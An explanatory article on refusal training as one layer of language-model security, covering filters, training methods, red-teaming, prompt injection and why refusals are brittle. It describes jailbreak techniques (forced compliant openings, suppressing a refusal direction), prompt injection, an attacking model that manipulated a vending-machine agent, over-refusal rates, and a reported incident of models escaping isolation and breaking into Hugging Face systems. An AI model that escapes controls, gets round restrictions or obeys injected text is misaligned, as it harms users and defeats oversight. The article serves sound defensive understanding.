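# Refusal training as one layer of security in language-model applications

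## What is a refusal, and what other protections surround it?

A refusal is a response in which a language model declines a request or gives only the help it can give safely. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and behind a growing number of "agents", which run code, send messages and operate other software on a person's behalf. They learn from enormous quantities of text, some of which concerns weapons, fraud and breaking into computers. Before releasing a model, its developer therefore uses refusal training to change the model's own behaviour, so that it declines harmful requests or safely limits its help with them.

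A refusal can be full or partial. A model asked for a piece of malicious software may decline outright, or it may explain how such software usually reaches a machine and how to remove it, without writing the program. A model can also refuse a legitimate request, which is called over-refusal, or fail to refuse when it should. A jailbreak is an input designed to cause the second error by making the model give help that its training taught it to refuse.

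The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members build advanced models, reports that developers typically combine several protections rather than relying on any single one. Each protection, including refusal training, is a layer that can stop a harmful request, response or action.

### Refusals and blocks

People who don't get what they asked for often cannot tell whether the model declined or a filter blocked the request or the response. A filter is a separate check, usually a trained classifier, on what goes into the model or comes out of it.

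*STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2026) makes the difference exact by defining the filters as a wrapper around the model. Let q be the request and m(q) the model's answer. One filter gives the request a score f(q) between 0 and 1, a second gives the answer a score g(m(q)), and the operator sets their respective thresholds, s and t. The system returns m(q) unchanged when f(q) < s and g(m(q)) < t. Otherwise it returns something else, such as an empty reply.

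A user can go without help for three reasons. The request may score too high. The request may pass and the model may comply, but the answer scores too high and never reaches the user. Or both scores may be low because the answer is itself a refusal, which is the only case in which the model refuses. An operator who replaces the empty reply with a polite apology makes these cases look alike. Some services do reveal the difference. McKenzie and colleagues note that users of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 could infer, through its programming interface, which component had stopped a request.

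When a harmful request fails against a finished product, the product's filters may have stopped it, and the same model may comply in another product without them. A model's inability to carry out a request can also be mistaken for a refusal. In *SoK*, Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025) reviewed 272 studies of attacks and defences and ran their own tests on 11 models. They found that the attack success rate (the share of attacks that obtain the prohibited help) was sometimes low only because the attack had garbled the request and the model failed to carry it out.

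### The layers and who controls them

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* distinguishes four parties involved in an application: the developers of a model, the services that host and run it, the organisations that offer applications to the public, and the users. One company can fill several of these roles, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. In other cases, a model developer sells access to an application developer, which sells a product to a customer whose employees type the requests.

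The model developer carries out *refusal training*, and every product built on the model inherits its effects. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on filters for Google's models, describes trained behaviour of this kind as the first line of defence against misuse, but not yet robust enough to prevent all of it.

A *system prompt* is a set of standing instructions that the application developer gives the model before the user's messages. It might confine a shopping assistant to questions about orders, or tell a medical product to direct users with emergencies to a telephone line. It takes almost no effort to write, but Hong and colleagues report that the effect of safety instructions depends heavily on their exact wording.

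An *input filter* checks the request before the model answers, and an *output filter* checks the answer before the user receives it. Most work on text, but an activation classifier works on the model's internal numerical state while the model writes. Separate input and output filters are now standard for the most capable models, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. Smaller firms can add their own. For example, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) mention moderation tools for developers who build on its models.

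*Human review* takes two forms. In the first, staff read conversations that an automated check has flagged, often after the user has received the answer. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists this kind of review among its tools for use after a model's launch, alongside classifiers, automated detection and investigations. In the second, a person approves an action before an agent carries it out.

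*Account enforcement* means restricting or closing the accounts of people who break the rules. Under OpenAI's policies, users who circumvent its safeguards can lose access. This layer usually acts after some misuse has happened, so it is useful for preventing further attempts.

*Tiered authorisation* gives users or agents different permissions according to verified identity, purpose or level of risk. A provider might reserve its strongest hacking or biology capabilities for vetted professionals. Permissions can also limit what an agent may do unsupervised. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), about a line of always-on agents, describes rules that let customers define what an agent may do on its own, with a separate check before it acts.

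| Layer | Who controls it | Information it works from |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Model developer | All the text in front of the model: system prompt, conversation, documents, web pages |
| System prompt | Application developer | Only what its author could foresee before the request arrived |
| Input and output filters | Model developer or hosting service; application developers can add more | The request, the answer or both; for an activation classifier, the model's internal state |
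| Human review | Provider's staff for flagged conversations; the customer for actions that need approval | The flagged conversation and perhaps the account's history, or the proposed action |
| Account enforcement | Whoever issues the account | The record of past use |
| Tiered authorisation | Model developer for capabilities; application developer and customer for an agent's permissions | Verified identity, stated purpose, riskiness of the capability |

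The right-hand column shows much of the reason for having more than one layer. A model works from the text of a conversation and usually can't reliably check who wrote it, while an investigator may know that the same person opened four accounts last week.

### Defence in depth and the Swiss cheese picture

Security engineers call this arrangement defence in depth, which means using several different protections so that one failure does not cause harm. The phrase comes from the military, where it describes successive lines of defence. The US National Security Agency brought the idea to information security, where it covers physical barriers such as locks and guards, technical controls such as encryption, and an organisation's procedures. A thief who steals a password still has to get past a second check, and may then find only encrypted files.

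The "Swiss cheese" picture comes instead from research on accidents. McKenzie and colleagues credit it to 1990 work by James Reason, a psychologist who studied how disasters happen in complicated systems. Each protection is a slice of cheese and each weakness is a hole. A hazard that passes through a hole in one slice usually meets solid cheese in the next, and harm follows only when the holes line up. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) applies the picture to AI, with slices for training the model, deploying it and monitoring it afterwards.

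McKenzie and colleagues treat the two terms as names for one concept, and in writing about AI they mostly are. But security differs from accidents because an attacker looks for places where the holes line up, rather than the holes lining up by chance. The picture is also reassuring only to the extent that the holes fall in different places, and the title of *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) is discouraging on that point.

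It helps to combine different kinds of protection. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) separates probabilistic controls, such as refusal training and filters, from deterministic ones, which hold whatever the model writes. For example, an agent with read-only access to a database cannot delete a record, however it is prompted. The survey recommends deterministic controls wherever a designer can state the desired property outside the model. Designers can do this for spending limits and lists of permitted websites, but developers have to rely on a model's or a person's judgement for questions such as whether a paragraph of chemistry is dangerous.

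### One request in two systems

Suppose a hospital technician learns that the hospital's file-transfer server has a known flaw. The managers do not want to take the server offline for a repair, so the technician asks an AI coding assistant for a short program that demonstrates the flaw on a test copy. The request is dual-use, meaning the help can serve both legitimate and harmful ends, and someone planning to rob the hospital could send the same request word for word.

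Suppose first that the assistant has every layer of protection. Before the technician types anything, the provider has decided what the account may do. If the provider reserves this kind of work for vetted security staff and the hospital has never applied for that access, the provider may block the request at this stage. Otherwise, the input filter scores the request and blocks it if the score is high.

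If the request passes, it reaches the model together with the system prompt, which might permit defensive work on machines that the user administers. The model may write the program, refuse, or only explain how to confirm that the server has the flaw and how to apply the repair. The technician's wording strongly affects which response the model gives. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from a sanctioned cyber-defence competition, so every request was legitimate. The models refused 12.2% of them. They refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", against 11.2% of equivalent requests without them, and the effect persisted when the user stated explicitly that the work was authorised.

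Suppose the model writes the program. The output filter can examine the code itself, which the input filter could not, and may withhold it even though the request looked mild. If the assistant is an agent that can also run the code, its permissions may confine it to the test copy, or a colleague may have to approve the run. Later, an automated monitor may flag the conversation for a reviewer, who finds either a month of routine hospital maintenance or a string of similar questions about other people's servers. If the reviewer finds questions about other people's servers, the provider can close the account.

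The technician and the robber sent identical text. Any layer that works from that text alone must treat them alike, so it will either help the robber or obstruct the technician. Only layers with other information, such as a verified employer or a history of use, have a basis for telling them apart.

Now send the request to a company of six people that sells a help-desk assistant to small organisations. It has downloaded an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the trained parameters for anyone to run, and has installed it on a rented server with a page of instructions as the system prompt. There are no tiers, no filters and no one who reads the logs. The instructions tell the model to discuss only routine office software. If the model follows them, or if its refusal training takes effect, the request stops. If neither happens, the program goes straight to whoever asked for it,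 and the company does not find out. (Had the company rented a hosted model instead, the host's own filters and account rules might still have applied.)

Refusal training and a system prompt form a single layer of protection. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) argues that practitioners commonly mistake them for two, and calls this mistake the "donut". In this comparison, a model with refusal training is a ring with a hole in the middle, and better training or a carefully worded prompt shrinks the hole without adding a second ring. I find the argument convincing. A system prompt deserves separate mention because a different party writes it, but it works only through the same model's behaviour, and an input that overcomes the model's training may well overcome its instructions too. The six-person company can add other layers, since the Frontier Model Forum notes that classifiers and user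 monitoring may also suit firms that build on other companies' models.

### Three threats

One threat is a malicious user who asks the model for prohibited help, either directly or through a jailbreak. Two other threats often come up in the same discussions, and refusal training affects them differently.

The attacker may be a third party whose text the model reads. An agent that summarises email for an honest user will also read messages from strangers, and one of those messages may contain an instruction to forward the user's files. This is prompt injection, an instruction that tries to override those of higher authority, often from inside a document or web page. The user has asked for nothing wrong, and the injected instruction may look harmless, since forwarding files is ordinary office work. It is harmful because a stranger gave it. The *Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey* concludes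 that training cannot guarantee that a model will always separate data from instructions, and proposes that untrusted text should never directly authorise an outside action.

The remaining threat is a model acting outside its instructions. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities, with some safeguards deliberately reduced, when the models got around the controls meant to isolate them. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI says no one had instructed the models to target Hugging Face. They had no harmful user request to refuse. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes a model evading its developer's or user's controls under "loss of control", which it lists separately from "cyber offense", a category that includes helping malicious people carry out attacks.

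From here on, the focus is on malicious users, because developers use refusal training mainly against them. The other two threats come up where a protection serves more than one purpose.

### The vocabulary in current use

Companies use different terms for these protections. For example, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026 partly in response to the Hugging Face incident, names four: model alignment, sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring. "Alignment" means getting the model to behave as its developer intends. This includes refusals, and also keeping an agent within its task when nobody is attacking it. Sandboxing limits the files, tools and networks that a model can reach. Blocking safeguards, which include filters, judge requests and actions and stop the dangerous ones. Monitoring covers detection, investigation and intervention, including most human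 review and account enforcement.

The account divides a model's life into research, use by OpenAI's own employees, and release to the public. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage. The balance between the layers of protection changes from stage to stage. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a detailed summary in the Japanese press, reports that OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring during research, partly because models at that stage have not finished the safety training required for release, and partly because the company believes alignment alone cannot yet prevent harm.

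When employees begin to use a model in their daily work, it can access the internet, internal messages and the company's source code. Isolation then offers less protection, and OpenAI adds the same classifiers against cyberattacks and biological weapons that it uses in public products. At public release, people who intend to misuse the model can use it, and the company relies on alignment, classifiers and later investigation, which can combine evidence from several accounts. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI also counts two restricted programmes, Daybreak for cyber defence and Rosalind for the life sciences, among its protections at this stage. Both are a form of tiered authorisation, since they offer stronger capabilities only to users OpenAI has vetted.

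## How is a model trained to refuse?

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of writing, a stage called pretraining. After pretraining, the model has no consistent tendency to refuse. If asked for instructions, it continues the text in a likely way, which often means giving the instructions. Developers train the model to refuse mainly during post-training, the stage that also turns it into an assistant.

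Developers sometimes leave out refusal training on purpose. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions a "helpful-only" version without safeguards that exists during training. Anthropic also lets outside evaluators test versions with harmlessness training, versions without it, or both. Refusal training changes what a model tends to write but leaves most of its knowledge in place, so testers can use a helpful-only version to estimate what someone could obtain by getting past the refusals.

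### From a written policy to a trained model

Refusal training starts with a written policy about which requests the model should help with, and how far. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. A policy can set different limits for different users. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), about a model released in September, describes stricter limits for people under 18 on subjects such as eating disorders and age-restricted goods. OpenAI trained the model itself to apply these limits, and to refuse more readily when the company has flagged a user as potentially high-risk.

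The developer then gathers example requests and an ideal answer to each. People can write the answers, or another model can draft them from the policy. Training on only harmful requests would teach the model to refuse everything, so developers mix in ordinary requests and harmless ones that sound dangerous. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, trained small models on 2,000 harmful requests, 4,000 ordinary conversations and 500 requests from two collections used to test for over-refusal.

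In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate the ideal answers. Write x for a request, y for its ideal answer and p(y | x) for the probability that the model gives that answer. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers so as to reduce

−log p(y | x)

This quantity is zero when the model is certain to give the ideal answer, and it grows as that answer becomes less likely. Models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Training makes each token of the ideal answer more probable, given the request and the answer's earlier tokens.

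Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model writes its own answers, often several to the same request, and a grader scores each one. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring answers less likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned model. The grader is typically another model that has either been trained on human judgements or been given the policy as text. This stage can cover requests for which nobody wrote an ideal answer. But the model learns whatever earns a high score, so if the grader gives full marks to any apology, the model will learn to apologise.

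The large developers describe this pipeline in varying detail. Google (2026) reports using supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to align its models with its content safety policies. Anthropic describes post-training and fine-tuning towards the values in its constitution, and mentions paid workers who choose between answers and try to provoke bad ones.

Refusal training works well on undisguised requests, even in fairly small models. Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025), in *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs*, tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and GPT-4.1 mini on 100 harmful instructions. Without a jailbreak, none of the three gave an answer that the test's grader counted as a successful attack. Disguised requests, and requests that a reasonable person might want answered, are harder to handle.

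### The balance between safety and helpfulness

A developer who wants both safe and useful answers has to combine two goals in one objective. Fang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *SafeThinker*, used a form that is easy to read. Simplified slightly, it is

L = α × L(refuse) + (1 − α) × L(help)

Training minimizes L, a weighted sum of L(refuse) and L(help). L(refuse) is the average of −log p(y | x) over harmful requests x, where the ideal answer y is a refusal. L(help) is the same average over harmless requests, where y is a useful answer. L(refuse) has weight α, which lies between 0 and 1, and L(help) has weight 1 − α. Fang and colleagues set α at 0.2, so four fifths of the weight fell on staying useful. The ratio of harmless to harmful examples has a similar effect. Yeo and colleagues used five harmless examples for every harmful one.

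In reinforcement learning the developer can strike the same balance in the score. Let S be the grader's mark for the safety of an answer and H its mark for helpfulness, both from 0 to 1. With a weight w on safety, the reward is

R = w × S + (1 − w) × H

The hospital technician in the earlier example wants a short program that demonstrates a known flaw in a file-transfer server. The model could write the program, explain how to check for the flaw and repair it, or refuse. The table shows the marks a grader might give these answers, with bold type for the answer that earns the most at each weight.

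| Answer | S | H | R at w = 0.2 | R at w = 0.6 | R at w = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the program | 0.3 | 1.0 | **0.86** | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| Explains how to check and repair | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.66 | **0.78** | 0.87 |
| Refuses | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.20 | 0.60 | **0.90** |

With these marks, training favours the program when w is below 0.40, the explanation when w is between 0.40 and about 0.86, and a refusal when w is higher. The same w applies to the technician and to a robber who sends the same words, so a higher w protects the hospital but leaves the technician with less help.

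Anthropic's models show this trade-off. In tests with cyber-related coding requests, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused legitimate ones more often. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless single requests on sensitive topics, but it gave undesirable answers to harmful ones somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

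A developer can also improve both safety and helpfulness by teaching the model better answers instead of changing the weight. If the model learned to give the technician an equally safe explanation rated 0.8 for helpfulness, that answer would score highest over a wider range of weights. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handled harmful requests more safely than its predecessors and was more helpful on legitimate ones.

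### How the grading changed

Over about three years, developers changed who or what judges an answer, and what the judge looks for.

The method that made chatbots practical was reinforcement learning from human feedback. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described it in early 2022, and Bai and colleagues at Anthropic soon applied it to harmlessness as well as helpfulness. People compared answers to the same request and picked the better one. A second model, the reward model, learned to give each answer a score r such that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B is

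1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If two answers have equal scores, a person is equally likely to prefer either one, and if the gap is large, the person is nearly certain to prefer the higher-scoring answer. The reward model then graded millions of answers that no person had read. This let people teach the model by judging answers, which is easier than writing ideal ones. But they had to read a lot of unpleasant material, and their choices did not record their reasons. When requests were harmful, they also tended to prefer evasive answers, so the model learned to be evasive.

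*Constitutional AI*, which Bai and colleagues published in December 2022, replaced human judgements about harm with a model's judgements based on a short list of written principles. In the first stage, a model answered a harmful request, criticised its answer against one of the principles, and rewrote it. Anthropic then fine-tuned the model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, a model compared pairs of answers according to the principles, and Anthropic used these comparisons to train the reward model. People still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness. Developers could change the standard by editing a page of text, without hiring people to label thousands of answers again. The resulting model also more often explained its objection to a request instead of giving an evasive answer.

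Under both methods, the model had to infer the rules from examples of good and bad answers. In December 2024, Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced *Deliberative Alignment*, a method that directly teaches the rules to reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. They gave a model a request with the relevant policy text and had it reason about the policy before answering. A judge model, which also had the policy, selected the good examples. The researchers then removed the policy from the requests and fine-tuned the model on these examples, so it learned to recall and apply the rules without being shown them. Finally, they trained the model with reinforcement learning, using a judge that could consult the policy.

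Training a model to reason about a request before answering can help even with a small set of harmful requests. Yeo and colleagues took 100 disguised harmful requests and had a larger model write down the intent behind each, followed by a safe answer. They then trained smaller models on these examples, along with harmless ones in the same format, to state the user's intent first. On Llama 3.1 8B, this lowered the success rate of an automated attack that repeatedly rewords a request from 88% to 19%. After ordinary additional safety training on plain harmful requests and safe answers, the rate was 98%. On GPT-4.1 mini, training models to state intent lowered the success rate of the same kind of attack from 98% to 40%, so it reduced the problem but did not solve it. The results suggest that what the examples teach can matter more than how many there are.

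The remaining change concerned the decision itself. Most refusal training had taught the model to sort requests into those it should answer and those it should decline. This works poorly for dual-use requests, where the harm often depends on how much detail the answer gives. In August 2025 Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI published *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, a method the company used for GPT-5. The grader assesses the safety and helpfulness of the answer the model has written, whatever the apparent intent of the request. The reward is a product,

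R = S × H

so an answer with S = 0 earns nothing, however useful it is. A weighted sum would still have paid it 1 − w.

For the technician's request, the product is 0.30 for the program, 0.54 for the explanation and 0 for the refusal, so the model learns to explain. In OpenAI's version, a refusal that offers a safe alternative earns some credit for helpfulness too. If the model could choose only between the program and the refusal, a weighted sum would make it switch abruptly at a weight of about 0.59.

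Grading the answer relies more on the grader, which has to recognise how much a paragraph would help an attacker. An answer may also look safe on its own even if the whole conversation looks unsafe. OpenAI therefore tests GPT-6 Astra on conversations about self-harm and violence in which usually no single message reveals harmful intent, and reports significant gains over earlier models.

### Training against an attacker

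A model can learn to handle every example in its training set and still fail when someone disguises a request in a new way. Developers look for such failures by attacking their own system, which is called red-teaming. In adversarial training, they turn the failures into new training examples, train the model on them, and attack it again.

People can carry out the attacks, but too slowly to produce enough examples for training. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* describes an earlier attempt to automate the work. A language model listed kinds of prohibited advice, and a separate attacking model learned to obtain each kind from ChatGPT. Moderation models and written rules supplied its reward. The researchers also tried to make the attacks more varied, since an attacking model tends to repeat a trick that works. Google DeepMind (2025) describes a similar automated system that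 constantly attacks its Gemini models in realistic ways.

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes the most extensive system of this kind. OpenAI trained GPT-Red, an attacking model, mainly on prompt injection, using as much computing power as in some of its largest post-training runs. In each training scenario, GPT-Red controlled one thing, such as part of a web page, the body of an email or a tool's output. It sent an attack, observed the response and tried again.

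OpenAI trained GPT-Red alongside a group of defending models. GPT-Red earned a reward when it caused a genuine failure, and a defender earned one when it resisted the attack and completed its original task. If resisting the attack had been enough, a defender could have done well by refusing to do anything. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger and more varied attacks to keep earning rewards. OpenAI then used GPT-Red to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6. It does not make GPT-Red available to the public because the model is trained to attack other models.

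GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of a set of scenarios it had not practised on, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. It also attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the live agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and to cancel another customer's order.

OpenAI has repeated this cycle several times, using GPT-Red or its precursors in training each main model since GPT-5.3. An early version found a kind of attack that succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1. The same kind succeeds less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, the main GPT-5.6 model. The model's ordinary abilities did not suffer, and OpenAI's tests for over-refusal found no sign that it had simply become more reluctant to help.

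A model trained against one attacker may learn to resist little beyond that attacker's methods. OpenAI reports that only about one in 2,000 of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections succeeds against GPT-5.6 Sol, but that model had trained on GPT-Red's attacks. The tests of GPT-6 Astra are more informative about unfamiliar attacks, and they cover jailbreaks by malicious users as well as prompt injection. Half of each fixed set of jailbreak prompts came from an attacking model whose output OpenAI had kept out of the training data. Another test used attackers that revised their approach over several turns and differed considerably from those in training. Astra refused most of the fixed prompts and did better than earlier models against the adaptive attackers, which suggests that some of the resistance carries over to attacks it wasn't trained on.

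### Safe actions as well as safe words

When a model can send money or delete files, training has to cover its actions as well as its words. An agent might make a purchase that nobody approved and then write the user an acceptable message, so the grader has to examine what the agent did.

OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on a large and varied set of examples of how the Model Spec applies in practice, including what counts as common sense when an agent works in someone's files or accounts. It also trained the model to take care with consequential actions and to follow a confirmation policy, which is a set of instructions on when the agent must stop and ask the user. During reinforcement learning, cheating and unauthorised actions reduced the model's reward.

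The tests put the model in realistic workplace software, with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions but always a safe way to finish the task. Without the confirmation policy, GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised payment or a data leak, in 18.8% of tests, and Astra did in 3.4%. With the policy, the rates fell to 8.0% and 3.0%. Sol, the older model, depended heavily on written instructions to behave carefully, while Astra was almost as careful without them as with them.

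These tests mostly cover agents that overstep while helping an honest user. The same training is also relevant to malicious users. OpenAI reports that Astra acts more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol when someone asks an agent to help with fraud or planning violence.

Training of this kind also carried over to a situation it did not cover. After its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, OpenAI built a test that offered a model an illegitimate shortcut through the surrounding test equipment whenever an assigned hacking problem proved too hard. GPT-5.6 Sol seriously attempted the shortcut in 55.4% of cases. Astra never did, although OpenAI had built no training environments to match the test. However, the test involved only two planted services, and Astra was less consistent in office tasks. When it met a warning or an access restriction in those tasks, it looked for a way round it in 19%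 of cases, compared with 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Why refusals can be brittle

Two findings from 2024 help explain why a model that refuses a plain request may comply with the same request in another form. Both come from research on the internals of open-weight models.

Qi and colleagues found that safety training mostly changes the first few words of an answer. They compared models before and after safety training, and measured at each position how far the probabilities of the next token had moved. The change was large at the start of an answer and small later on. Fang and colleagues express this as a formula. If p₀ is the model before safety training, p the model after it, and T a position early in the answer, then for every later position t

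p(next token at t | text so far) ≈ p₀(next token at t | text so far)

The ideal refusals used as training examples nearly always open with an apology or a statement that the model cannot help. After such an opening, even a model with no safety training tends to continue with a refusal, because such sentences usually continue that way. Fine-tuning can therefore reach a low value of L(refuse) by changing only the opening. If something prevents the usual opening, little of the training applies to what comes next.

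Xie and colleagues tested harmful requests on Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model. Plain requests succeeded 2.4% of the time, but 86.8% succeeded when the researchers forced the answer to begin in a compliant way. More refusal training of the ordinary kind cut the rate for plain requests to 0.2%, but the rate with a forced beginning only fell to 82.7%. A test that used only plain requests would have suggested that the problem had almost disappeared.

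The other finding, by Arditi and colleagues, concerns the model's internal state. As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of thousands of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space with as many dimensions. Harmful and harmless requests lead to points that differ, on average, along a particular direction. In 13 open-weight models, Arditi and colleagues found a single direction that largely controlled refusal. Suppressing it made the models comply with harmful requests, and strengthening it made them refuse harmless ones.

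Changing this direction by hand requires access to the model's internals, so the finding matters most for open-weight models, whose users can remove refusals altogether. But attacks that use only text may weaken the same mechanism. Xie and colleagues found that the model's internal state pointed markedly less in the refusal direction when it was reading a jailbreak. Refusal probably depends on more than one direction, since Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) later found several independent directions that affect it. Even so, a behaviour that depends on a few directions has few backups when one of them fails.

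### Training refusals to go deeper

Qi and colleagues proposed a remedy for the first problem, which is to train on answers that start badly and then recover. The model sees a harmful request followed by the opening of a harmful answer, and it has to switch to a refusal from there. If h(k) stands for the first k tokens of the harmful answer and r for the refusal, the safety term now includes

−log p(r | x, h(k))

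so the model has to learn refusal at many positions in an answer. Xie and colleagues combined this with a treatment for the second problem and called the result DeepRefusal. They first located the refusal direction. Then, while fine-tuning the model, they suppressed that direction at randomly chosen layers and positions, and still required a refusal. The model had to learn to produce refusals even when its usual mechanism was out of action.

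Their results for Llama 3 8B allow a comparison of the parts. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

| Additional training | Plain harmful request | Compliant opening forced | Refusal direction suppressed | Request disguised as a coding task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | 86.8 | 92.5 | 87.1 |
| Ordinary refusal training | 0.2 | 82.7 | 83.5 | 58.8 |
| Recovery from bad openings | 0.6 | 3.0 | 77.7 | 46.7 |
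| Random suppression only | 0.0 | 83.7 | 0.0 | 5.2 |
| DeepRefusal (both) | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Practice in recovering from bad openings fixed that weakness but did little for the internal one, while random suppression fixed the internal weakness but did little for bad openings. The two weaknesses are therefore separate, at least in this model, and fixing one does not necessarily fix the other. The results in the coding-task column are encouraging because DeepRefusal's training included no attacks of that kind.

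Xie and colleagues report about 95% fewer successful attacks on average across four small models. However, requests disguised as coding tasks still succeeded 73.5% of the time on Mistral 7B, and suppressing the refusal direction still worked in 36.9% of cases on Llama 2 7B. After the training, Llama 3 8B kept nearly all of its general knowledge, but its conversation quality score fell from 6.89 to 5.94 out of 10. Stronger suppression during training also made the model refuse more harmless requests. With suppression at every layer and position, it refused 49.5% of the harmless requests in a test for over-refusal, compared with 28.5% at the setting the researchers chose.

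SafeThinker, built by Fang and colleagues, uses refusal training as one part of a larger system. They trained a copy of the model, the "twin", to recover from bad openings. The training used only 256 harmful requests, with openings of up to 100 tokens, alongside ordinary examples to keep the twin useful. A small classifier sorts each request based on the original model's internal state. If the request is clearly harmful, the system returns a fixed refusal. If it looks harmless, the twin answers, in case the classifier is wrong. If the classification is uncertain, the original model and the twin generate the answer together, and the twin takes over whenever their predictions for the next token diverge too far.

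The full system performed well on two small models. On Qwen 2.5 7B, an attack that repeatedly rewords its request succeeded 70% of the time against the original model and never against the full system, though another family of disguised requests still succeeded 9.4% of the time, down from 43.2%. Only the twin's contribution to these results comes from refusal training, and Fang and colleagues also tested the twin alone on Llama 3 8B. When they forced the response to begin with ten compliant tokens, 81.5% of attacks succeeded against the original model, 3.3% against the full system and 0.6% against the twin. The full system sends some of these requests down the shared route, where the original model still influences the wording. The full system did better than the twin on requests hidden inside layers of fiction, where none succeeded against it and 6.6% succeeded against the twin.

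## Why do developers keep refusals but not rely on them alone?

Refusal training has improved a great deal, but developers still treat it as one layer of security. OpenAI calls GPT-6 Astra its most robust model so far against jailbreaks, but expects that any model based on deep learning will have some universal jailbreaks, which work on many prohibited requests without being redesigned for each one.

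The case against relying on refusals alone has five premises:

1. A learned behaviour carries no guarantee on inputs that differ from the training examples.
2. The developer's instructions and untrusted text reach the model through the same channel.
3. The model cannot verify who is asking.
4. The model may receive only one harmless-looking part of a larger task.
5. Retraining a model takes longer than updating a filter.

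Each of these five reasons could be true without the others, and some have much better evidence than others. Most also apply to filters, which are usually trained too and often work from the same text. This affects which other defenses a developer should add.

### Learned behaviour and new inputs

Refusal training lowers a model's average error over a set of examples rather than creating a fixed rule, such as read-only access to a database. A model with a very low average error can still fail completely on an input that nobody thought to include. DeepRefusal, for example, stopped nearly every attack on one small model but left another vulnerable to most requests disguised as coding tasks.

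An attacker can also try again. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a one in a thousand chance of success, 100 attempts have about a 10% chance of at least one success, and 1,000 attempts have about a 63% chance. Real attempts are not independent, so the chance is higher for someone who learns from each refusal and lower for someone who keeps varying an idea that the model handles well. OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks over several turns allow a set number of attempts, and the model passes only if it avoids unsafe help in all of them.

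Refusals can be useful even if they sometimes fail, especially when an attacker needs many of them to fail. OpenAI expects that a novice trying to make a biological weapon would need repeated help with specific problems at many stages, so it is less concerned about a single response that gets past a single layer. Suppose a project needs k useful answers and a disguise works on each request independently with probability q. The attacker gets every answer on the first try with probability qᵏ, which is about one in a thousand when q is one half and k is 10.

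A universal jailbreak largely removes this advantage, because an input that works at one stage will probably work at the others. OpenAI prioritizes these reusable attacks. In hacking, a single answer containing a working exploit may be enough, so the company also tracks narrower failures that would enable an important step towards severe harm.

Refusals can fail on some inputs, and so can a filter that is a trained classifier. OpenAI trains Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers so that the two are less likely to fail on the same inputs.

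### One channel for instructions and data

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (December 2025), David C explained the problem of the shared channel by comparing it with an older problem, SQL injection. David C is a technical director at the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government body that advises on computer security. SQL is a language that programs use to query databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types SQL into an ordinary field on a web page, and the database runs it as a command. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the user's text so that the database never treats the text as a command.

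Language models have no enforced boundary between instructions and data. A model receives the system prompt, the user's message and any documents as one sequence of tokens, and predicts the next token. Developers can mark which parts are data and train the model to give priority to instructions from people with more authority. But the model learns to respect these distinctions the same way it learns everything else, so they are only as reliable as its training. In David C's example, a recruiter's system uses a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden an instruction to approve it.

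David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its own privileges. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argues that nobody can fully fix the model, and that prompt injection may never go away the way SQL injection largely has.

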